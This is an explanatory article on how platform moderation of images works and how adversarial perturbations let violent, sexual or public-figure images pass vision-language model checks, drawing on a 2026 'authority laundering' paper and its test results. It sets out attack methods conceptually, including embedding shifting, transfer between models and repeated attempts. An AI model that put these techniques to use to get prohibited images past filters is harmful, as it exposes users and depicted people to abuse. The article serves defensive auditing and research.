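# Evasion of content moderation filters through a platform's vision-language model

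## How platforms screen images and what the vision-language model adds

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text. Some VLMs also produce or edit images. Many online platforms offer a VLM as an assistant and also run moderation filters, which automatically block or flag content under the platform's rules. People evade these filters by getting the assistant to describe, edit or produce a violent, sexual or copyrighted picture that a filter would have rejected if they had posted it directly. The picture can pass for permitted content because the platform's own assistant worked on it.

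How far anyone gets this way depends on the other layers of protection between the upload and the finished picture, and a large platform has many. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a useful example because it publishes system cards, which are safety reports that accompany its new models. It released three image models in 2026: ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, 2.5 in September and 2.6 in November. By November people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so human reviewers can inspect only a small fraction of them. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describe nearly the same set of layers. Images 2.6 has its own card, which appears on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. That card is the best starting point for an audit of 2.6, because OpenAI's description of its layers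 changed noticeably between 2.0 and 2.5, in under five months.

### One photograph on its way through

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a boxer with a cut above one eye and asks the assistant to make the cut look worse. The user may be designing a film poster, or may want to pass the picture off as evidence of an assault.

The platform first compares the photograph with known illegal images. Software reduces it to a perceptual hash, a digital fingerprint that still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file, and looks for that fingerprint on lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers who accept uploads to consider hash matching, and warns that they need both the software and a list, which not every supplier provides together. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes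 the company's own matching against material that its child safety team has flagged or that comes from a library vetted by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card mentions this layer of screening.

The boxer image matches nothing on the hash lists. A newly made abusive image wouldn't match either, because the lists cover only images that somebody has already found.

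An image classifier screens pictures that nobody has catalogued. It typically starts by converting the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Images with similar content have similar embeddings. The *CSAM detection API reference* from the moderation vendor Hive describes a classifier that computes embeddings and then uses them to score each class. In one sample result, the scores are 0.98 for abuse material, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for everything else.

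Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. The boxer photograph's embedding is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), that of another photograph from the same fight is (0.7, 0.2, 0.3), and that of a birthday cake is (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The two fight pictures are about 0.14 apart, while the cake is about 1.07 from the boxer. From the boxer's embedding, the classifier computes a violence score of 0.62. The filter acts if the score reaches the classifier threshold, which the platform sets. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter blocks the photograph, and with 0.8 it lets it through. A lower threshold catches more prohibited pictures but also more sports photography, so the platform has to decide which mistake is worse. It can set different thresholds for different subjects. Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, told two US senators that the company's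 video generator Sora applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content when the subject of a video appeared to be under 18.

The text is checked next. "Make the cut look worse" is innocent by itself, so there is no reason for a text filter that never receives the photograph to block it. For Images 2.0, OpenAI described this stage as a set of safety classifiers that examine the request before it reaches the image generator. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes "LLM-based policy checks" at the same point, in which a large language model assesses the request against the rules. The 2.5 card also adds a combined analysis of the input image and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. The boxer example needs this kind of check because the photograph and the sentence each look ordinary separately.

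The VLM then either accepts the request or explains why it won't help, and this is the step users notice. This behaviour comes from the model's training and is distinct from the filters around it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) treated refusals by the chat model as one layer and the blocking of prompts and outputs as others. In the 2026 cards, OpenAI uses a single heading, "Upstream Refusals", for whatever stops a request before it reaches the image generator. It doesn't specify whether the conversational model or a separate one performs the policy check, so a tester who receives a refusal can't tell from the cards which component produced it.

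The usual measure of this step is the acceptance rate, the share of requests reaching the model that it carries out instead of refusing. To continue the invented example, if 200 edit requests arrive, the filters stop 20, and the model carries out 153 of the remaining 180, the acceptance rate is 85 percent. Dividing by all 200 requests would give 76.5 percent, so a published rate means little without its denominator. If a later check blocks 9 of the 153 finished pictures, users receive 144, but the acceptance rate is still 85 percent.

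A model may also change a request instead of accepting or refusing it outright. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, which adds reasoning and web search to image generation, and OpenAI trained it to turn a prohibited request into a safe one and carry that out. For example, it might draw the boxer with a bandage. A tester who counts every returned picture as a failure will overstate how often moderation fails in this mode.

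The model that judges a request may or may not be the one that generates the image. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model, a type that builds a picture by removing noise in steps, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into the chat model itself. Unlike an image made from scratch, an edit keeps part of the upload. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a model that is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos and at changing only what the user asked to change. This is an improvement for ordinary users, but it presumably also makes the input check more important, since more of whatever the photo contained will remain in the result.

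OpenAI uses a second model to check both what goes into the image generator and what comes out. It calls this a "safety reasoning model" and describes it as a multimodal model trained to reason about the intent of prompts and about content policies. The model examines all the text and images sent to the image generation tool and blocks generation if any of it breaks the rules. It then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The output check matters most for a request like the boxer's, because how bad the cut looks can't be judged until the picture exists. In OpenAI's own adversarial tests of the two Images 2.5 models, between 1 and 1.5 percent of prompts ended in a prohibited picture that all the safeguards had missed.

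Human review is the last step, and most images never reach it. In its child safety work, OpenAI brings in human experts only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. The 2.5 card mentions human reviewers only in connection with biological misuse, where they work alongside automated systems and the company can suspend accounts. The volume of images makes wider human review impractical. Four billion images a week is roughly 570 million a day, and if the filters sent one in ten thousand to a person, reviewers would face 57,000 images daily.

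Scores therefore also set the order of the review queue. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier whose score helps reviewers decide which images to check first. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that it flagged 48 percent fewer images in early testing while finding the same number of abusive ones. According to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of its flags on production images as new abuse material. That is a good result for ordering a queue, but it would be a poor one for a system that reported people to the police without human review, since more than a quarter of the flags were not confirmed.

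### The app and the programming interface

Developers can use the same image models in their own products through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) stated that the API model had the same safety guardrails as image generation in ChatGPT. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 and the moderation section of the current developer guide do not repeat that statement, so it is now less clear whether the same layers protect developers' products.

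The documents do show a large overlap. The evaluations in the 2.5 card cover GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare, the two models that developers get. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide states that the company filters all prompts and generated images. When a filter blocks something, the API can report whether this happened at the input or output stage, along with a broad category such as violence. A developer who logs these reports can tell roughly which layer is blocking content.

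There are at least three differences, though. First, developers can choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive level. Second, they can call the image generator directly, without a conversational model, which presumably leaves only the filters to screen the request. Third, Park wrote in 2024 that OpenAI applied the hash list from Take It Down, a service for removing sexual images of minors, to every image upload across its products, except for customers who met strict requirements for an exemption.

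Some developers believe OpenAI's API is stricter than ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several complain that the API blocked harmless requests, sometimes at the output stage, and that ChatGPT then carried them out. Another developer, who uses only the API, had not run into the problem. These are anecdotes, and the same prompt can produce a different image on each attempt, so one block and one success don't establish that the filters differ. They are still a decent reason to test the app and the API separately and report a result for each.

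### Why platforms turned to VLMs for moderation

A single-purpose classifier trained to detect violence can score how closely a picture resembles the violent pictures in its training set, but it cannot take into account that the blood comes from a boxing match or that the user wants more of it. A VLM can process the photograph, the request and the earlier conversation together. OpenAI's wording moved in this direction between April and September 2026, from text classifiers to policy checks by a language model and a joint analysis of image and prompt.

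A platform can also give such a model its rules in writing. To change what a classifier blocks, a team has to collect and label new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available moderation models, instead takes the policy as part of its input. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that teams can therefore revise a policy quickly, and that the model gives its reasoning for each decision. Those models classify messages and chats, so they illustrate the method more than its use on photographs. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* describes a child-safety hackathon where participants valued a model's ability to turn long internal policy documents into working moderation prompts. They also found that it needed more work before it could fully interpret interleaved context, which matters because context is one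 of the two main reasons to use a VLM.

Platforms still use classifiers. Google's Content Safety API works on embeddings instead of raw images, which Tech Coalition says improves privacy and reduces latency. Low latency matters for a check that must run on every upload.

Another drawback of general-purpose VLMs, which classifiers don't share, is that some refuse to judge the material they are given. Their developers trained them to turn away sexual and violent content, and they may still do so when a platform asks them to classify it. The software then receives a refusal instead of a label. If it treats the refusal as a block, the platform will reject medical photographs and war reporting. If it treats the missing label as "no violation found", some of the worst pictures will pass. It is more sensible to send these cases to a person or a dedicated classifier, but the platform must have built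 a way to do that. A model trained specifically for moderation, like OpenAI's monitor, should refuse less often. This is hard to check for CSAM because, as OpenAI points out, US law forbids testing AI models with such material, even if it is simulated.

### Moderator, assistant, editor

A VLM can hold three different jobs on a platform, and the word "approved" means something different in each.

A vision-language model used as a moderator receives content and a rule and judges whether the content breaks the rule. OpenAI's safety reasoning model does this. The platform can measure the model's errors on pictures that people have already labelled, and can adjust the threshold at which it acts.

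A vision-language model used as an assistant tries to help with a user's request. It may refuse, but its task is not to classify the photograph. If it describes the boxer's injury, or suggests how a make-up artist might exaggerate it, the model has treated the request as acceptable without checking the picture against the platform's rules on violence, unless the developer built in that check.

A vision-language model used as an editor changes the picture, either by generating the result itself or by passing instructions to a separate image generator. For example, users had Grok, the assistant on the social network X, alter photographs of real people. The platform has to judge both the upload and the result, because a harmless upload can be edited into a harmful image.

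One product can combine the assistant, the editor and the moderator. In ChatGPT, users interact with the assistant and the editor in a single conversation and don't see the moderator, so a finished picture looks to them like a single system's decision.

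## When a model's agreement is taken as proof that content is allowed

A user who sees Grok edit a photograph may conclude that X permits the result. A platform's engineers may make the same assumption and skip a later check because the assistant has already agreed to the task. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and two colleagues at ETH Zurich call the weight that people and platforms give to such a decision "compliance authority". Their paper, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), describes how someone could exploit it deliberately.

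Epistemic authority is the trust people place in a model's statements, as when someone asks Grok whether a news photograph is genuine and believes the answer. A model has compliance authority when its willingness to produce something is taken as proof that the content is allowed. For example, a platform might host a picture because Grok was willing to make it. Authority laundering means using a model's reputation, of either kind, to pass off a claim or a picture that people or filters would otherwise reject. It only works with a model that has such a reputation, since nobody would be reassured that a model with no safeguards had agreed to draw something.

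### The attacker, the model and the observer

The threat model has three parties. The model is the platform's VLM. The adversary supplies the image and, on some platforms, the accompanying text, and doesn't need to know how the model works internally or what hidden instructions the platform gives it. The observer receives the result and is usually a person, but can be software such as the image generator.

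An attack has to meet two conditions. The model's response must serve the adversary's purpose, and the observer must be unable to tell the conversation from a reference the adversary has chosen. For misinformation, the reference is an ordinary exchange about an ordinary photograph. The attack fails if the model calls a genuine photograph fake but the picture is visibly distorted, because readers will suspect something. It also fails if the picture looks fine but the model answers correctly.

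Meeting both conditions requires a perceptual discrepancy, a difference between what the model processes and what a person sees in the same image. Zhang and colleagues work out how much an attacker could gain from one by imagining a "perception oracle", an attacker with complete control over the model's perception. The oracle shows one picture to the observer and an entirely different one to the model, and in some settings also chooses the question. No real attacker has this much control, so if the oracle can't obtain some response, no real attacker can obtain it through a perceptual discrepancy either.

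The limit rules out some attacks. Suppose an attacker wants Grok to announce that Elon Musk died today, and an ordinary user asks who died today. Grok can search the news, and no picture would make "Elon Musk" an honest answer. But an attacker who also controls the question has more options, because a vague question can get a truthful answer that readers misunderstand when they see it with the picture.

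The oracle is also useful to a platform's own engineers. They can suppose that the model perceives every prohibited upload as harmless and ask which later component would still block the image. If none would, the platform is relying entirely on the model's perception.

### The reversed disguise in filter evasion

Zhang and colleagues describe four families of attack. Three of them exploit epistemic authority by spreading false stories, misidentifying people or promoting inferior products, and in all three the picture has to look innocent to the people who see it. Filter evasion is the only family that exploits compliance authority. In this family, people must recognise the forbidden content while the model misses it, because a gory photograph is useless to somebody who wants to spread gore if viewers can't tell what it shows.

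The attack works only if the image generator and the model that judges the request interpret the uploaded image differently. When the user asks for an edit, the generator has to work from the gore visible in the upload. If it used the judging model's interpretation instead, it would return a harmless picture and the attacker would gain nothing.

This reversal helps the defender in one respect. A moderator who sees an image that has evaded the filter will recognize the violation immediately, as will users, who can report it, whereas a moderator may find nothing wrong with an image altered to spread misinformation. The difficulty is getting the image in front of a person, because few images reach human review.

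Compliance authority matters when other users, or later checks, treat the model's decision as a reason to allow the picture. Sometimes the attacker wants the picture for private use and is the only observer. The model's reputation then has no one to influence, and "laundering" seems too strong a word for getting past a filter.

The paper names violent imagery, sexual content and copyrighted material as content an attacker might get past a filter, but its filter experiments cover only nudity, the removal of clothing and the protection of public figures. Extending the results to violence seems reasonable, since perceptual discrepancies aren't specific to nudity. Extending them to copyrighted material is less certain, because such material often carries a title or a logo, and the researchers found that images with prominent text were harder to disguise, probably because VLMs are good at reading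 text.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stabbing victim and asks the assistant to sharpen it, but the model identifies it as a bowl of fruit. Sharpening a picture of fruit breaks no rule, and Zhang and colleagues describe a model in this position as acting honestly and within policy on what it perceives. The error occurs before the model decides whether to help, and that decision would be correct if the picture showed fruit.

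Refusal training changes that later decision. A developer gives the model examples of requests it should turn down and rewards it for doing so, until it reliably refuses to edit pictures of stabbings. The attack can succeed even if the model refuses every stabbing it recognises, because it hasn't recognised that this picture shows one. Training it on thousands more examples of stabbings to refuse therefore wouldn't help much.

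In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user phrases or sets up a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. The user might claim that the stabbing photograph is a still from a film. The model recognizes the victim correctly but makes the wrong decision. Refusal training can reduce this kind of mistake.

Both failures can put the same prohibited picture on the platform, so a tester can't tell them apart from the output alone. Asking the model to describe the upload helps. If it describes a stabbing and edits the photograph anyway, the cause is a jailbreak or a gap in the rules, but if it describes fruit, the model misperceived the image. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a longer answer sometimes named the object that the model had wrongly perceived.

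The paper concludes that refusal training and other alignment-based defences are irrelevant to these attacks, but one of its experiments suggests that this is slightly overstated. The researchers altered a screenshot of a news report about a drug arrest so that models would wrongly name Elon Musk as its subject. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anybody, so the attack failed. With a second article, about the death of a South Korean actor, both models named Musk every time. A model can therefore resist the attack if it consistently refuses a task regardless of what the picture shows. This is of limited use against violent imagery, because the equivalent rule would be to refuse all photo editing.

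### A worked example of what acceptance proves

In an illustrative example, a platform receives 100,000 images, of which 1 percent, or 1,000, break the rules. Its model accepts 2 percent of the violating images and 98 percent of the others. It therefore accepts 20 violating images and 97,020 permitted ones, so the chance that an accepted image breaks the rules is 20 in 97,040, or about 0.02 percent, compared with 1 percent before the model's decision. Acceptance is strong evidence here that an image is permitted, and a platform would be sensible to give it some weight.

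If uploaders of violating images learn how to get 90 percent of them accepted, the model accepts 900 violating images and the same 97,020 permitted ones, so 0.92 percent of accepted images are violations. That is barely below the 1 percent among all uploaded images, so acceptance provides almost no evidence that an image is permitted.

Attackers can do damage without being so widespread. The middle row of this table assumes that only a tenth of the violating images come from people who can get 90 percent of theirs accepted, and that the rest are ordinary uploads.

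| Who uploads the violating images | Violating images accepted | Permitted images accepted | Chance that an accepted image breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only | 20 of 1,000 | 97,020 of 99,000 | 0.02% |
| One tenth from skilled evaders | 108 of 1,000 | 97,020 of 99,000 | 0.11% |
| Skilled evaders only | 900 of 1,000 | 97,020 of 99,000 | 0.92% |

In the middle row, the chance of a violation is still low, but it is more than five times what the platform believes. The skilled evaders account for 90 of the 108 violating images that get through.

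The platform might not notice any of this, because the share of violating pictures the model accepts depends on the pictures as well as the model. If its engineers test the model on a fixed set of ordinary violating pictures, the model will still accept 2 percent of them, since nobody has disguised those pictures.

An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if a defence stopped 95 percent of attempts, an attacker could test many variants privately before using one in public. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of acceptance, 45 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts resemble one another, so they are probably not independent, and the number needed could be much higher.

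The arithmetic also applies to the paper's claim that a model's acceptance can counteract signals from other filters. A platform might combine its checks into one estimate of risk. If an image filter puts a picture's chance of breaking the rules at 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1) and the model then accepts the picture, the platform should multiply the odds by the acceptance rate for violating images divided by the acceptance rate for permitted ones. With the ordinary rates, this ratio is 0.02 / 0.98, or 1/49, and the estimate falls to 2 percent. With the skilled evaders' rate, it is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, and the estimate should fall only to 48 percent. Both calculations assume that the filter and the model make their mistakes independently. A platform that still used the ordinary rates for skilled evaders would allow a picture that had nearly an even chance of breaking its rules.

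### Whether platforms count acceptance as clearance

It is much less clear whether any platform combines its checks in this way. Zhang and colleagues write that platforms host content a model has willingly processed, but they cite no platform document to support this. In February 2026 they reported their findings to xAI, which then developed Grok, and received no response.

In the weak version of this claim, the model's refusal is one of several barriers, so a picture the model accepts has one fewer to pass. This is clearly true of some platforms. OpenAI (2025) called the chat model's refusals a "first line of defense" for GPT-4o's image generation. In the strong version, the model's acceptance is treated as a ruling that the content complies, and it overrides other checks. Public documents from OpenAI, Meta and X offer little support for the strong version.

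By contrast, according to OpenAI's documents, its safety reasoning model still checks requests that have passed the earlier policy check. In the company's published results for Images 2.0 in standard mode, its adversarial prompts produced 685 images that its automated grader judged to break the rules. The check on prompts would have caught 529 of these, and the check on images would have caught 129 of the remaining 156, leaving 27. If OpenAI had treated a pass at the first check as clearance, all 156 would have reached users, nearly six times as many.

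A second check can also miss prohibited content. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an OpenAI image model accepted most of the disguised nude images, and the results kept the explicit content. OpenAI's test results do not fill the gaps in the paper's coverage. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 0.64 percent of adversarial prompts about violence produced a prohibited image that passed all of the Sunburst model's safeguards, but its list of policy areas has no separate entry for copyright.

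Meta comes closest to treating a model's agreement as formal clearance. In January 2025 it announced that large language models would give "a second opinion on some content", according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). By May, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), these models were removing content from human review queues when the company was highly confident that it broke no rule, so the model's judgement replaced a later human check. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have taken over roughly half of the company's human moderation requests, and that Meta plans to exceed 90 percent for some types of content.

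But Meta trained these models on its Community Standards to work as moderators. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta also promises that a new system will take over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests, and that people will keep making the most consequential decisions. An assistant's willingness to help has not been tested this way as a measure of compliance. I think Meta's arrangement is still exposed to the threat in the paper, perhaps more than an assistant is, because a moderating model that misperceives a picture can remove it from the queue where a person would have recognised it.

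X's rules give users no reason to treat Grok's agreement as permission. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause in X's terms that makes users responsible for their prompts and outputs. In January 2026, X's safety team warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. SpaceXSI, which now runs Grok, has similar terms for the separate Grok app. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to evaluate whether an output is appropriate before they share it.

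Terms like these determine who is responsible for outputs, but they are weak evidence about how the software works. A company can hold users responsible for every output and still run fewer checks on pictures its own assistant made.

The simpler explanation for what happens on X is that posts are published by default. Users can tag Grok's account to get a reply and can post its outputs directly (CREATe, 2026). Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* adds that exchanges with the account can be visible to everyone on the platform, and that the account has weaker content rules than the Grok app. In its risk assessment for the EU, X (2025) says that posts remain eligible for recommendation until its systems flag them. So if Grok produces a picture and no filter flags it, other users will see it, whether or not anyone at X regards Grok's agreement as a judgement about the rules.

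That assessment covers the year to June 2025, before the wave of sexualised Grok edits that began late that year. More detailed evidence may come from an inquiry the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*. The inquiry covers several issues, including whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform.

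## Altered images that the model misreads

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to a prohibited image that can make a model misread it, though people can still recognise the original.

### Why small changes add up

Many image models take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple violence filter is a linear scorer, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average absolute value of 0.001.

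Suppose someone changes every number in the image by at most 0.01, which is 1 percent of its range and hard to see. One such change moves the score by only about 0.00001. But if all the changes push the score in the same direction, the total shift is 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5. The total grows with the number of inputs, even though no single change gets larger. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this explanation.

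The effect of subtracting 1.5 from the raw score *s* depends on how the filter uses that score. Suppose the filter converts *s* into a violence score between 0 and 1 with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−s). The boxer photograph's violence score of 0.62 means that *s* is 0.49. Subtracting 1.5 from *s* reduces the violence score to 0.27, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 no longer blocks the photograph. A picture that started at 0.98 would fall only to 0.92 and would still be blocked. In this toy example, a more confident verdict is harder to reverse, but commercial filters that were 98 or 99 percent confident have still reversed their verdicts, as described below.

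Random graininess of the same size shifts the score far less, because about half of the changes raise it and half lower it. If all the weights are equally large, the typical net shift is about 0.004, nearly 400 times smaller than the calculated one. A filter can therefore cope well with poor-quality photographs and still be easy to mislead deliberately.

The arithmetic also works in the other direction. Adding 1.5 would raise the boxer's violence score from 0.62 to 0.88, and a platform that had set its threshold at 0.8 to allow sports photography would block the picture. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this reverse error, in which moderation models misclassify safe images as unsafe. A platform therefore can't solve the problem just by lowering its threshold, because that would make safe images easier to suppress.

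Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent on altered digits that people could still read easily.

Modern networks are not linear, though, and research since 2019 has cast doubt on the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that a network behaves linearly around a given picture. The altered pictures lay outside the original picture's linear region, and the networks were more non-linear in the direction of the alteration than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews several rival explanations and points out that some linear classifiers don't have the weakness. The linear scorer still illustrates well how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it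 doesn't describe what happens inside a VLM.

### Moving a picture's embedding

A VLM that acts as an assistant converts a picture into an embedding and works from that, usually without producing a single violence score that an attacker could lower. An attacker can instead try to move the embedding of a prohibited picture towards that of a harmless one. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an early version of this technique by Sabour and colleagues, who altered one picture until a network's internal representation of it resembled that of another. When they converted the representation back into an image, it looked like the second picture.

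In the first section's invented three-number example, the boxer's embedding was (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and the cake's was (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), about 1.07 apart. Suppose that many small pixel changes move the boxer's embedding to (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), which is 0.14 from the cake's and 0.93 from where it started. A classifier that works on the embedding will give the altered image a low violence score, and an assistant that uses the same embedding will describe a cake and have no reason to refuse an edit.

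The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) identifies sharing one representation across many tasks as a general weakness. Developers want this sharing, but it can let an altered image mislead the model across tasks and questions, even when the attacker doesn't know what the model will be asked.

Attackers can't see inside most commercial models, so they depend on transfer, in which an alteration calculated on one model also misleads another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) suggests that transfer happens because image models rely partly on patterns that help them classify pictures correctly but that tiny changes can disrupt. Models trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar patterns, so a change that disrupts them in one model will often disrupt them in another.

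Whether an image altered to fool one VLM also fools another seems to depend mostly on the vision encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared models whose encoders had been made more resistant to altered images. It found limited transfer between different groups of encoders, even when the models shared the same language model.

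Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that their alterations transferred to commercial models whose design they didn't know. In one passage they attribute this to low-level perceptual representations that different models share, and in another to the alteration working at the level of concepts. They have some evidence for the second explanation. When they started with random noise instead of a photograph and moved its embedding towards a short description of a celebrity smoking, a faint figure and fragments of the words appeared in the noise. On either explanation, a company gains little protection by keeping its model's internal workings secret.

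Newer models still misread altered images. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

### Three tests of image filters

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of rule on commercial image models. One banned all nudity, another seemed to protect only women, and the third protected public figures.

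For the nudity test, the researchers chose ten explicit images. Two commercial nudity classifiers flagged all ten as pornographic, with average confidence of 99.5 and 98.4 percent, and three image models refused every request to produce new versions of them. The researchers then moved each image's embedding towards those of ten pictures of harmless objects, which gave 100 altered images. With these, the image models accepted 70 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the model and the type of harmless object. The researchers checked the results by eye and found that the explicit content remained.

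Both classifiers also changed their label to neutral for the altered images, with average confidence of 91.8 and 90.7 percent. Many platforms send human reviewers the cases that a classifier labels with low confidence. Under such a policy, no reviewer would have seen these images, because both classifiers gave the wrong label with high confidence.

The second test used requests to remove clothing from AI-generated pictures of ten men and ten women. X had strengthened its moderation of edits to pictures of women after the wave of sexualised Grok edits in late 2025. Grok's image model accepted every request for the men's pictures and refused every identical request for the women's. The researchers then made ten altered versions of each woman's picture, each with an embedding that resembled that of a different man's picture. Acceptance for the women's pictures rose from 0 to 81 percent. In a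 random sample of 15 percent of the results, about a dozen pictures, the model had edited the original woman rather than substituting the man.

A rule that covered everyone would prevent this form of evasion, because disguising a woman as a man would no longer help. But the nudity test shows that the rule wouldn't be sufficient.

In the third test, a Google image model refused to generate new pictures of ten public figures from their photographs. The researchers then altered each photograph so that the model would misread it as each of ten AI-generated faces in turn, and the share of requests it accepted rose from 0 to 86 percent. They again inspected a random 15 percent of the results. Most depicted the public figure exactly, but some showed only a lookalike with changed features, so somewhat fewer than 86 percent of requests produced a convincing picture of the public figure.

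This table gives the results by model. The nudity test results combine the two types of harmless object, with 50 altered images for each.

| Rule | Image model | Accepted before alteration | Accepted after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudity | Grok Imagine Image Pro | 0% | 92% |
| No nudity | GPT 5.4 Image 2 | 0% | 94% |
| No nudity | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 0% | 82% |
| No removal of women's clothing | Grok Imagine Image Pro | 0% | 81% |
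| No pictures of public figures | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 0% | 86% |

Each group of 100 altered images comes from only ten originals, so the differences between models are less informative than they look. But the change from complete refusal to more than 80 percent acceptance is far too large for the small number of originals to explain.

The most worrying result for a platform with several filters is probably that the same 100 images misled two classifiers and, most of the time, three image models from different companies. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that people who combine defences hope each layer has different weaknesses. If two filters each missed 2 percent of prohibited pictures and their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.04 percent, but that calculation fails when the same alteration misleads both.

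The results for OpenAI may also be out of date. The test used the model released as ChatGPT Images 2.0, and OpenAI has since released two newer versions and added its joint analysis of image and prompt. These changes might help, but if the joint analysis relies on a similar embedding, it will misread the same pictures. Only a new test can show whether the problem remains.

### Why the result still shows the original subject

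The attack depends on the image generator and the judging model interpreting the same upload differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the two use different information. The part of the system that applies the rules probably relies on the embedding, which the attacker has moved, while the image generator reproduces the upload's visible content, which has hardly changed.

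The researchers inferred this from inputs and outputs alone, because the systems are closed, and they word the explanation cautiously. The results would look the same if a single network did both jobs, using a rough representation of the picture to decide and finer detail to draw. That is a real possibility for OpenAI, which built GPT-4o's image generation into the chat model.

The explanation also doesn't show why the OpenAI model returned explicit pictures, since OpenAI describes a check on the finished picture as well as on the upload. The finished picture is a new image, so altering the upload wouldn't necessarily affect how a filter reads it. Perhaps enough of the alteration survived in the output to mislead the second check too. The output check may instead have applied a looser standard or run differently for API requests. An auditor would want to know which, because the remedies are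 different.

### What weakens the attack

Zhang and colleagues report that their changes to images tend to leave faint patterns, especially in high-resolution pictures, and that an attentive person could notice them. They consider this a limitation, but it matters less for filter evasion, where the attacker may not mind a little noise in the upload.

Models can sometimes detect the patterns too. The researchers showed three assistants an AI-generated portrait of a woman beside an altered copy, and all three treated the pair as two different people. When asked which picture was altered, all three chose correctly and cited the visible noise, but they didn't use it to correct their reading. Picking the altered image out of a pair is also much easier than finding one among millions of uploads.

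Prominent text makes the attack harder. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, but models still read the article correctly if the question directed them to the text. Images of medicine packets needed much larger changes than ordinary photographs, and even then the models often mentioned the real words on the packet. This may help platforms moderate memes and branded material, but most violent and sexual photographs contain no text.

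The success of these attacks depends most on how much the image can be changed. In a separate experiment on recognising celebrities, the researchers altered photographs of ten people so that models would mistake each person for each of the others. Halving the maximum change cut the rate at which models named the intended wrong person to nearly zero for all four models tested, and doubling it raised the rate substantially.

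Smaller changes may be more useful against filters than the near-zero result suggests, because that result is for the harder task of producing a particular wrong answer. Evading a rule about public figures requires only that the model fail to recognise the person. At the normal level of change, the models named the intended wrong person in 22 to 54 percent of cases, but they failed to recognise the right person in 84 to 96 percent. Even with the smaller change, most models reversed their preference in a comparison of two watches.

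Ordinary file handling doesn't reliably remove the alteration. The researchers report that their images still worked after common forms of degradation, and that even a screenshot of one misled reverse image search. Resizing or recompressing uploads may therefore not protect a platform.

### Why image jailbreaks transfer less well

Researchers can also alter an image so that it acts as a jailbreak, getting the model to answer harmful questions it would normally refuse. The evidence mostly suggests that these images transfer between models less readily than the ones above.

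In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 openly available VLMs. An image calculated to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image calculated for eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on models outside the group.

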